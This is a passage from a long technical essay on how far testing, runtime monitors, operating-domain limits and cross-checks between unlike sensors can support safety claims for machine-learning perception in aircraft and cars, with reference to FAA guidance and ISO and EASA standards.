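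Koopman still sees a use for testing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his position paper, suggests using observed road data to imagine wider classes of unusual situations, and giving the vehicle a way to detect surprises. The second suggestion again relies on an OOD detector, and it is uncertain what share of surprises the detector would catch.

### Three billion hours without an event

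A test gives the strongest evidence when it runs for a long time without a failure. If a failure has probability q in each hour, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n hours without a failure, a team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the hourly failure rate is below 3/n.

To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a team needs 3 billion failure-free test hours. That is more than 100 times the 28 million flight hours in which the A330's pitch-down happened once. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Road vehicles have easier targets. For a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, Koopman recommends testing for three to ten times that distance, or 300 million to 1 billion miles. The upper figure is about 25 round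 trips on every road in the world.

Butler and Finelli examine ways around this for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, even one failure would take 10¹⁰ hours to appear on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They then consider extrapolating from the improvement after each repair. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

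Redundancy doesn't remove the problem, because redundant programs may not fail independently. Suppose tests show that each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the team could easily conclude that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

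Computers have since made testing much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulated tests can now be very long, but doubts about the test equipment and whether it judges the answers correctly then become more important. They found their basic message still valid after 20 years. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

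### Starting from more than ignorance

Engineers rarely start with no knowledge, and Bayesian statistics gives them a way to use what they know. Littlewood and Strigini first calculate what follows without it. After t₀ failure-free hours, an observer with no prior belief should give a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

that the next t hours will also be free of failure. After 10,000 good hours, the chance of another 10,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 90,000 is 10%. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need to have seen a billion.

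A strong prior belief shortens the test, but it needs evidence of its own, and a good record with similar products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, which is only 90% after eight successes. In another example, Littlewood and Strigini require a median time to failure of a million hours and allow a thousand hours of testing. To conclude from that test that the system meets the requirement, an observer essentially has to believe it beforehand.

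Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to turn an expert's uncertain belief into a cautious claim. In an example with invented figures, not taken from the paper, an expert is 90% confident that a simple check has no faults and will never fail, but can't say anything about the other 10%. After 10,000 flights without a failure, the most pessimistic assumption is that, if the check can fail, it does so about once in 10,000 flights. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would add less risk. The chance of a failure on the next flight is then about 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 10⁻⁴ without the expert's belief.

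To reach 10⁻⁹ per flight, the expert would need about 39 million failure-free flights instead of a billion. This reduction depends on the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good engineering practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. An expert might reasonably believe that a range test with a few lines of code has no faults, but nobody could believe this of a runway network that is known to make mistakes.

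### Can anyone say what a new kind is?

Good–Turing and the stopping rule both count kinds of scene, so their results depend on how the team defines a kind. If the team sorts 100,000 scenes only into day and night, no kind appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is zero. If it describes each scene with twenty factors of five levels each, nearly every scene may be unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red light, is an edge case. Under a catalogue with an entry for "pedestrian", this child would not be a new kind. His 2018 slides show a system missing a person who stands next to a light pole, which would also be an ordinary scene in most catalogues. Software can do the sorting, but Hauer and colleagues warn that the number of kinds then depends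 on how the software measures similarity.

A kind is useful for a coverage claim if the monitor treats all its members alike. Even for an ADIRU, the ten output conditions were too coarse for this, and a count by condition would not have shown the 2008 spikes as new. For a network, nobody knows which scenes belong together until the network has failed on some of them.

### Will anyone notice it?

Reviewers can count a new kind of condition only if they recognise it as new. If they recognise one new kind in ten and file the rest under familiar headings, the number of kinds seen once should have been about 400 instead of 40, and the missing mass is ten times the estimate. In the driving data with six types, the researchers created the types by hand and assigned every scenario to one of them, so a seventh could not appear.

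People can't review every image, and if the OOD detector chooses which ones they see, they will never see the unfamiliar scenes it misses, which are the failures they are meant to count. A random sample avoids this problem. The runway camera's team can also find errors without first recognising the scene as strange, by comparing the camera's position with another navigation source, but a pedestrian detector has no such reference on an ordinary street.

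Noticing is also the weakest assumption for the ADIRU fleet, because its records can miss brief faults.

### Are the observations independent?

The calculations treat each observation as an independent random draw from the conditions in service. Suppose the 100,000 scenes are video frames from 500 approaches. An unusual kind of glare that occurs on one approach may fill 50 frames, so it isn't counted as a condition seen only once. If every rare condition lasts for several frames, the estimate is zero. If the team instead counts approaches and finds 12 kinds of condition that each occurred on only one approach, it should expect 12/500 new kinds per approach, or about one every 42 approaches.

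Even 500 approaches aren't independent if they all took place at one airport in one summer. Similarly, Hauer and colleagues argue that collecting more driving data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in the mountains.

One weather system or a new style of runway lighting can affect the cameras on a whole fleet on the same day. ADIRUs on different aircraft fail much more independently, since most hardware faults begin in one unit. Their failures aren't completely independent, though, because two of the three spike events came from the same unit. An analyst can allow for this by counting affected units as well as events.

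### Does the system stay the same?

Experience can accumulate only while the observed system stays the same. ADIRUs of one design can be in service for decades, so hours from every unit count towards the same total until the manufacturer changes the design. Ageing and small differences between production batches weaken the assumption that the system stays the same, but do not invalidate it.

A retrained network counts as a new system for this estimate. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 250 hours a month and the developer updates the network monthly. Each version collects 250,000 hours. Even if none of those hours contains a failure, the developer can claim only a rate below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 12,000 times a target of 10⁻⁹. Adding the hours of earlier versions would require evidence that the update made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can raise the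 failure rate by any amount, and that long failure-free running seems to be the only way to rule this out.

The team can reuse some of the old data by replaying recorded approaches through the new version and counting its errors, as long as it kept those recordings out of the training set. It can then re-estimate p after each update, but it can never train on the held-out recordings, which are a random sample of the most realistic data available. The recordings also go out of date as airports change their lighting and new vehicles appear on the taxiways, so the team has to keep adding recent approaches. With a few hundred failures per version, the team could tell a p of 0.9 from one of 0.99, but it could not support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

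## Can the claim be moved to something finite?

A list of the scenes that cause errors has no natural end. A designer can instead make the coverage claim about the ways an output can be wrong, whether it is wrong at all, a few measured operating conditions, or agreement with a different kind of sensor. Each option needs its own assumption, which may be no easier to defend than a value of p.

### Listing wrong outputs

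Countless scenes can make a network miss a pedestrian, but they all produce the same error in its output. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) lists four errors for a car's object detector: a missed object, a reported object that does not exist, a wrong position, and a wrong speed. A detector can also assign the wrong class or deliver its results late.

An analyst can show that such a list is complete. The detector either reports a real object or misses it, and each reported object either matches a real one or is false. A matched pair can differ only in the output fields, such as position, size, class, speed and time. The analyst can therefore go through the data format field by field, using it as they would use an ADIRU's drawings. The runway camera's list is even shorter because its four corners are only eight numbers. Each number can go wrong in much the same ways as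 the angle from a vane.

For errors in the output, p is then 1. The list still leaves out hazards the format has no field for, such as a flooded road. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to vehicle failures, sorts the entries by consequence. A missed car can keep the vehicle from braking when it should, and a falsely detected one can make it brake unnecessarily.

Each entry also needs a duration. In highway tests, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that when the car ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, the safety controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. The controller braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. A tester who injected only shorter gaps could have missed this, much as a single spike would not have exposed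 the A330's flaw.

### Turning the list into tests

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built a monitor around a list of output errors. They tried it in a simulator on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The method has four steps:

1. Draw the system as modules and outputs. The part they monitored has a camera detector, a lidar detector, a radar detector and a sensor fusion module that merges their results. Each module produces one output, a set of obstacles.
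2. Give each output its failure modes. It may miss an obstacle or report a false one, place an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or assign the wrong class. That makes 12 failure modes for the four outputs. Each module also has one of its own, for a total of 16.
3. Write consistency tests between pairs of outputs. One test fails if the two outputs contain different numbers of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover. Another pairs up the closest obstacles and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart. A third fails if paired obstacles have different classes. Six pairs of outputs with three tests each make 18 tests.
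4. Work out from the pattern of passes and failures which failure modes are present.

The last step is necessary because a failed comparison shows that something is wrong but not which output is at fault. Suppose, in a simplified version of one of their examples, that there are only two tests, and that each fails whenever either of its outputs is wrong:

| Wrong outputs | Camera against lidar | Camera against fused output |
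|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail |
| Fused output | Pass | Fail |
| Lidar and fused output | Fail | Fail |

If at most one output is wrong, the pattern identifies it. If two may be wrong, a double failure could mean either that the camera alone is wrong or that the other two both are.

Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the failures correctly when no more than κ are present. This is true exactly when no two different sets of up to κ failures can produce the same results, a condition they took from research on computers with several processors. The two-test example is 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable. For the 18 tests on Apollo, the guarantee depends on how reliable each test is:

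| Assumed behaviour of a test | Failures the monitor is sure to identify |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever anything it checks is wrong | Up to 5 |
| The same, but may pass if everything it checks is wrong | Up to 3 |
| May pass whenever anything it checks is wrong | None |

The bottom row is the realistic one. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a false obstacle elsewhere, its count still matches the lidar's and the counting test passes, though the position test may catch the error. Antonante and colleagues describe tests of this kind as the easiest to build, and assume them for the version of their monitor that does not use probabilities.

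The experiments used ten scripted scenes, including an overturned truck, a cyclist and two turkeys, at different times of day and in different weather. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 sets of results, or about eight minutes of driving. The best monitor used training examples to estimate how likely each test was to miss a failure or raise a false alarm. It correctly classified 93.30% of the failure modes as present or absent. Its accuracy was 96.72% for outputs alone and 83.03% for modules.

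Those percentages include correct verdicts of "absent", so they do not measure detection coverage. Recall, the share of actual failures that the monitor identified, is a closer measure, and it was 67.12%. Detecting that something was wrong was easier than identifying the failure, and most of the methods had a recall above 80% for detection. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was more accurate for detection than the probabilistic monitor (89.09% against 76.67%).

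The paper also derives a statistical guarantee that most of the methods will average fewer than one mistake per set of results. The guarantee requires independent samples of the failures that will occur in service, and results taken 0.3 seconds apart in ten scripted scenes don't meet that requirement.

In another scene, a deer, which was not in the monitor's training data, crossed the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so a comparison failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The monitor did not need a list of causes that mentioned deer. But the deer then left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres the camera and the lidar both missed it, so they agreed with each other and every test passed.

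A list of output errors thus supports the claim that a monitor catches a stated share of missed objects, misplaced objects and so on, whatever the cause. But that share still depends on the mix of causes, just as coverage of a sensor's biases depends on their size. For example, a comparison with lidar might catch most of the pedestrians a camera misses because of glare but far fewer of those it misses because of fog. So although the list of errors is complete, c_listed is now an average over an open-ended set of causes in unknown proportions.

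### An entry for everything unknown

Antonante and colleagues assume that the designer knows the system's failure modes, for instance from an FMEA or FTA. They do not consider this restrictive, because the designer can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to the list. This makes the list formally complete, but the added entry helps the monitor only if some test responds to such failures.

If no test does, the results are the same whether the unknown failure is present or absent. "No failure" and "unknown failure" are then different sets of failures with the same test results, so by the paper's condition the system is not even 1-diagnosable. In the most favourable case, adding the entry would cut the guarantee from five failures to none. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the condition. The original guarantee depended on the list being complete, and the new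 entry removes that condition.

The designer could instead declare that an unknown camera failure tends to make the comparison with the lidar fail. The probabilistic monitor would then need the probability of that happening. It learns such probabilities from labelled examples, but there are no labelled examples of an unknown failure, so the designer would have to guess.

The Apollo experiment had an entry of nearly this kind. The camera module's only failure mode was "out-of-distribution sample", which nominally covers every unfamiliar scene. In the ground-truth labels, the team marked this mode as present whenever the module's output was wrong and absent otherwise, so the label gave no information about the cause of the error. Like the ADIRU's "indeterminate output", it gave a tester no particular fault to inject.

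### Counting errors instead of unfamiliar images

A team can also skip error categories and record only whether each output was correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging every monitor this way. It defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which the network is correct, so a perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside that scope. The scope is specific to one network and changes when the developer retrains it.

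One advantage is that nobody has to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can tell which of the network's answers are wrong.

They also tested whether a perfect OOD detector would be enough. They combined three ordinary image collections with nine kinds of shifted data each and used two network designs, which gave 54 test cases. They knew which images were shifted, so they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. When the shifted images showed objects of unknown classes, this ideal detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the shifted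 images were altered pictures or deliberate attacks. The ranking of six real detectors also differed depending on whether they were scored on errors caught or on shifts recognised.

The 7% depends on how many of the test images are shifted. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images and on every image of an unknown class. If half of all images are of unknown classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% are, it catches 14%, because most errors now occur on ordinary images.

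Error-based evaluation also changes how developers build monitors. Many monitors learn what is normal from the network's training images, but *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which adopts the same approach, notes that networks often misclassify some of those images. Guérin and colleagues found 127 misclassified images among 50,000. When they removed such images before fitting one monitor, its average recall rose from 75% to 77% with no loss of precision.

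A team can estimate total coverage from a random sample of errors without knowing p. If it collects 200 errors at random from service and the monitor caught 180 of them, total coverage is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 94%. The team doesn't need to know which errors had a listed cause, but it does need the correct answers and a sample with the same mix of conditions as future service.

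That mix can matter a great deal. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in landing images. A domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. An OOD monitor checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the training images. An error-based monitor checked whether the network's internal values lay within the ranges seen when it was right. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images, under a strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway. The percentages below follow from their results:

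| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| OOD | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Error-based | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| All three | 48.0% | 40.8% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be expected to catch the same percentage of errors as the percentage of images it rejected. By this standard, the domain and OOD monitors did only slightly better than chance, while the error-based monitor did almost twice as well. On images with heavy noise, the error-based monitor did worse than chance, catching 5.8% of errors while rejecting 13.2% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every noisy image and so caught every error. A team that measured coverage on clean images would therefore have the wrong figure for noisy ones.

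Ferreira and colleagues, who also favour judging monitors by errors, want the tests to include every threat that a safety analysis identifies. The list of conditions is therefore still useful, even though the definition of coverage no longer depends on it.

### Restricting the operating domain

A team can also try to close the list by narrowing the conditions in which the system may operate until it can measure all of them. The runway experiment had a domain of this kind, with limits on six numbers:

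| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The written domain also requires distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, only one runway in the permitted position, clear daylight and no adverse weather.

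Satellite navigation and inertial sensors can supply the six numbers, and a simple rule can check them. These sensors have ordinary failure lists, so an engineer could defend a coverage claim for the domain monitor in the classical way. But that claim is only that the monitor detects when the aircraft leaves the domain. It bears on the network's errors only if the parameters include everything that affects the network.

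In this experiment they did not. The domain monitor accepted 79.5% of the test images, and the network made an error on about 19.6% of those, compared with 20.2% of all images. Dario and colleagues could check only the six numbers because their images had no weather or lighting data, so a fuller monitor might have done better.

For an aircraft one nautical mile from the runway, on a 3° path with its wings level, all six numbers are fixed, but the image still depends on which runway it is, what surrounds it, how worn the paint is and where the shadows fall. The training set had 22 runways, and the test images showed 79 others. The written domain would also allow a low sun over tarmac still wet from an earlier shower.

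Dario and colleagues demonstrated the gap by altering the test images without changing the six numbers. With five kinds of alteration at three strengths, the share of images with errors rose to between 24% and 82%. Fog would be outside the written domain, but a blurred or noisy camera image would not, and neither would show up in the six numbers.

The team could add conditions, such as a sun at least 20° above the horizon, which a computer can calculate from the time and the aircraft's position, and an airport report of a dry surface. It could also limit the system to one runway and collect data from thousands of approaches there. Each step removes some variation, and the last would make the test data much more like the images in service. The remaining variation would include vehicles, repainting and construction work. The team could easily add "nothing unusual on the runway" to the domain,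 but checking that condition requires another perception system.

Restriction also reduces availability. The domain monitor rejected about a fifth of the test images, and the network had been right on more than three-quarters of those. Even in the dataset made for this task, 36% of the training images were outside the six ranges, and the team had to discard them.

### Comparing unlike sensors

A comparison with another kind of sensor needs no list of causes or conditions. It needs two measurements of the same thing and a tolerance. If a lidar checks a camera for missed objects, its coverage is

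coverage = 1 − Pr(lidar also misses the object, given that the camera misses it).

This one probability replaces p, c_listed and c_unlisted. It is small if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons. For example, glare can blind a camera without affecting a radar's distance measurements.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide the data to estimate it. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table gives shares calculated from their counts. The fourth column is the share that both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

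| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both, if independent | Both, measured | Camera's misses that lidar finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 24% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 42% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same object more often than independence predicts. Distance explains part of the excess, because far objects are hard for both sensors. But even within 10 metres, the joint miss rate was about 1.8 times the rate predicted by independence. Differences between objects probably explain some of the rest. Both detectors missed 37.1% of pedestrians, for example, but only 23.0% of cars.

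These rates are not estimates for a finished vehicle. A detection counted only if it overlapped the true position enough and the detector was confident enough, so some "missed" objects were merely misplaced. Cao and colleagues also point out that the labels depend on the pair of detectors. The rates are still good evidence against assuming independence just because one sensor uses ambient light and the other laser pulses.

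*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows that testing two systems would take far less data if they failed independently. To support a joint error rate of 10⁻⁹ per trial, a team would only have to show that each system fails less than once in about 32,000 trials. By the paper's formula, that takes about 117,000 error-free trials for each system at 95% confidence, compared with 3 billion for the pair as a whole.

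In their experiments, the errors of two networks had a correlation close to 0.60 on simple image recognition tasks, even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting values. If two such networks are each wrong on 1% of images, they are both wrong on about 0.6%, instead of the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues could train the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a simplified version of using different sensors, lowered the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the potential reduction in test data.

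Testing cannot easily confirm independence at such low error rates, as with Butler and Finelli's redundant programs. If two systems each fail once in 32,000 trials, a correlation of about 0.00003 would double their joint error rate, and a test of 117,000 trials could not detect that correlation.

The way a designer combines the sensors can also remove their independence. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that merging camera, radar and lidar data into one channel provides overlapping views but not independent subsystems. If the system needs all three to interpret the scene, mud on the camera lens can affect the combined result. In the Apollo experiment, nine of the 18 tests compared a sensor's output with a fused output partly derived from it, so the experiment had fewer than 18 independent checks.

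*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes other faults that undermine the assumption. Software can freeze or delay data before fusion, and weather can combine with sensor wear or misalignment. The combined symptoms may look like ordinary clutter, so the fusion software may treat them as real objects.

In the deer example, camera and lidar shared another weakness. They are physically different, but both relied on trained networks to recognise obstacles. A check that uses distances without recognising objects avoids some of this dependence. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* checks for missed and false objects with an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground have something on them. Such a map can show that something is in the lane even if no network has learned to recognise deer. It cannot check the object's class, and the paper acknowledges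 that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors.

The runway camera has a better cross-check than most road sensors, because satellite navigation measures the same position without using the image. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network is wrong on one approach in 10,000 and satellite navigation on one in 100,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on one approach in a billion. As with two ADIRUs, a rare shared cause could make that figure far too low, such as both positions relying on the same outdated airport database. But an engineer can look for a shared database, clock or power supply on the system's drawings, which is easier than listing every scene that could mislead the network.

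## What do safety standards accept in place of a complete list?

A designer still has to persuade a regulator to accept a coverage claim. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliners without asking for proof that the manufacturer's list of failures is complete. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough, though manufacturers may propose others.

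Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they go through everything the aircraft and its systems are meant to do and ask how each function could be lost or go wrong. This produces a list of failure conditions, such as the false pitch-down on the A330. The FAA writes that this step requires "experienced engineering judgment to ensure completeness", along with early discussion between the manufacturer and the authority. The manufacturer also supplies a description that "establishes correctness and completeness" and traces the work behind the conclusions. A reviewer can question any step in that work, but the guidance contains no test that would reveal a missing condition.

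SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) is the industry's handbook for this work. It offers a systematic process but states that other processes "may be equally effective". When a manufacturer reuses an existing design in a similar application, service experience can supplement the analysis.

The FAA accepts substitutes for several things that nobody can fully list or measure:

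| What engineers cannot list or measure | What the FAA accepts |
|---|---|
| Every failure mode of every part in modern microcircuits | An FMEA of functions, made more cautious to compensate |
| How severe the weather could get | Limits set by certification standards and precedent |
| Mistakes in requirements, design and software | A development process whose rigour depends on the possible harm |
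| The probability of crew errors | Review by pilots and other specialists, with simulator or flight tests if needed |
| The ways an evacuation could unfold | Required design features or specific reliability tests for the equipment |

The last row gives the closest precedent for learned perception. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the usual probability analysis because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that no one can calculate its probability. It has not found suitable scenarios for showing compliance, so it specifies what the equipment must have or do. A regulator could treat a perception network the same way, but would need to know which design features make such a network safe.

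### Designs that tolerate a missing entry

The FAA protects against an incomplete list mainly through a design rule, which requires the manufacturer to assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. Engineers can apply this rule without knowing every cause of failure. For the runway camera, they would assume that the network reports a wrong position and ask whether the aircraft survives. Checking the reported position against satellite navigation might ensure that it does.

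Under the rule, the FAA also treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two cameras running copies of the same network would therefore count as one element for errors that both could make.

There is an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say could not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to justify this exception. It depends on the same kind of judgement that Driscoll criticised in designers who dismiss real failure modes as "not credible".

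The FAA also warns that a bottom-up FMEA typically covers only the dominant failure modes, not obscure ones such as an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can defeat the monitor. It suggests using a fault tree to find where such a failure could cause a catastrophe, then looking there for less obvious modes. It also recommends testing, where necessary, to find failures that cause intermittent or erroneous behaviour. Repeated spikes from an ADIRU are an example of such behaviour, though a tester would still have to choose the right spacing between them.

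When an FMEA covers functions instead of parts, analysts can compensate by assuming that every failure mode leads to the condition they are worried about. Melcher and colleagues did much the same when they counted a cracked pressure sensor towards both false and missed alarms. This gives an upper limit on how often the condition occurs, even if analysts don't know exactly how the part misbehaves. They still need to know how often the part fails, and that rate is unknown for a network in unfamiliar scenes.

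Failures that no monitor catches get a limit of their own. If a hidden failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the manufacturer must first try to eliminate it, for example with a better monitor. If that is impractical, its failure rate multiplied by the time it can stay hidden should normally not exceed 1/1,000. At the ADIRU's predicted rate of 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ undetected failures per hour, that allows

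0.001 / (0.72 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 140 hours.

A stricter rule applies when a hidden failure and one other failure would together be catastrophic. The analyst must assume that the hidden failure has already happened and show that the other would occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. That limit holds even if the analyst has badly underestimated how likely the hidden failure is.

### The assumption behind one in a billion

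The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. British regulators developed the figure, building on their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together.

Analysing every hazard to check that the total stayed below 10⁻⁷ proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

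10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The best-known number in aviation safety therefore depends on a guess about how many such conditions an aircraft has. If an aircraft had 300, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be three times what the regulators intended. Many conditions may be well below their limits, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a less safe aircraft.

The FAA keeps the figure because service experience has shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. But a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

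### Conditions fixed by agreement

Weather has no natural upper limit, but manufacturers have to consider only the severity that certification standards and precedent have established. The FAA's list of weather conditions is therefore finite by convention, and decades of flying provide a check on that convention.

The FAA also publishes tables of accepted probabilities for some conditions, such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a gust at the design limit. The tables give no accepted figure for air colder than −70 °C, and a manufacturer who wants to use a probability below 1 has to justify it. They don't cover glare or the height of the sun.

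For a condition the aircraft is designed to fly in, such as cloud that requires flying on instruments, the assumed probability is usually 1. This could matter a great deal for the runway camera. Suppose, with invented figures, that low sun over wet tarmac occurs on 1% of approaches and the network misplaces the runway on one in 1,000 of those. This condition then causes an error on one in 100,000 approaches. If the FAA treated it like instrument weather, the assessed error rate would be one in 1,000, and the manufacturer could not use the condition's rarity to offset the network's weakness in it.

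### Mistakes have no failure rate

The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. A development error is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. An error can cause a failure or change a failure's effects, but the FAA does not count the error itself as a failure. The A330's flawed algorithm was an error in this sense, since nothing in the flight control computers had broken.

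Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing everything it does, but a complex system has too many states to test or even identify. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. These activities include checking that the requirements are complete and correct, so engineers still have to judge completeness, but they do so without quantifying it.

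A network that misreads glare fits this category better than it fits an FMEA. No part has changed since delivery, and the same image would have produced the same mistake then. The error may come from missing training data, an unsuitable design or an inadequate specification, which are closer to development errors than to component failures.

The FAA allows a short list of consequences for a complex system. Its example is equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be complicated, but the possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. A list for the runway camera could be equally short. Neither list includes the probability of each entry, and the FAA relies on process to address the part of that probability due to errors.

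### Unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, addresses the gap more directly. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. Developers who use it sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones by testing.

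ISO 21448 allows some scenarios to remain in the unknown hazardous area, but the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough, and then watch for new hazards once the vehicles are in use. The developer can therefore admit that p is below 1. Showing that the risk is low enough is difficult, because the argument is subject to the same statistical limits as any claim about conditions nobody has seen.

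UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, is built around a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls for the developer to consider. Like the CV-HAZOP checklist, these lists make it harder to forget a known problem but do not measure what is missing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, cite UL 4600 as part of a wider trend towards setting objectives without prescribing how to meet them.

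ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the road-vehicle standards to artificial intelligence. It includes completeness among the properties a developer should consider for a dataset. However, a dataset can only be complete relative to a description of the conditions of use, and that description may leave something out.

### Aviation's unfinished standard for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning similarly defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the operating domain for the intended application. The developer defines "sufficiently" in its own data requirements. The agency also asks for a means of monitoring whether inputs stay within the operating domain. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

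The more detailed text is meant to come from a standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, by a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development and described it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. According to *WG-114*, the working group's page on EUROCAE's site, the target is now 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

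Until then, a manufacturer has no published joint standard to cite on how complete the training data or the monitored conditions must be. An application for the runway camera would depend heavily on what the manufacturer and the authority agreed.

### Where a detector enters the argument

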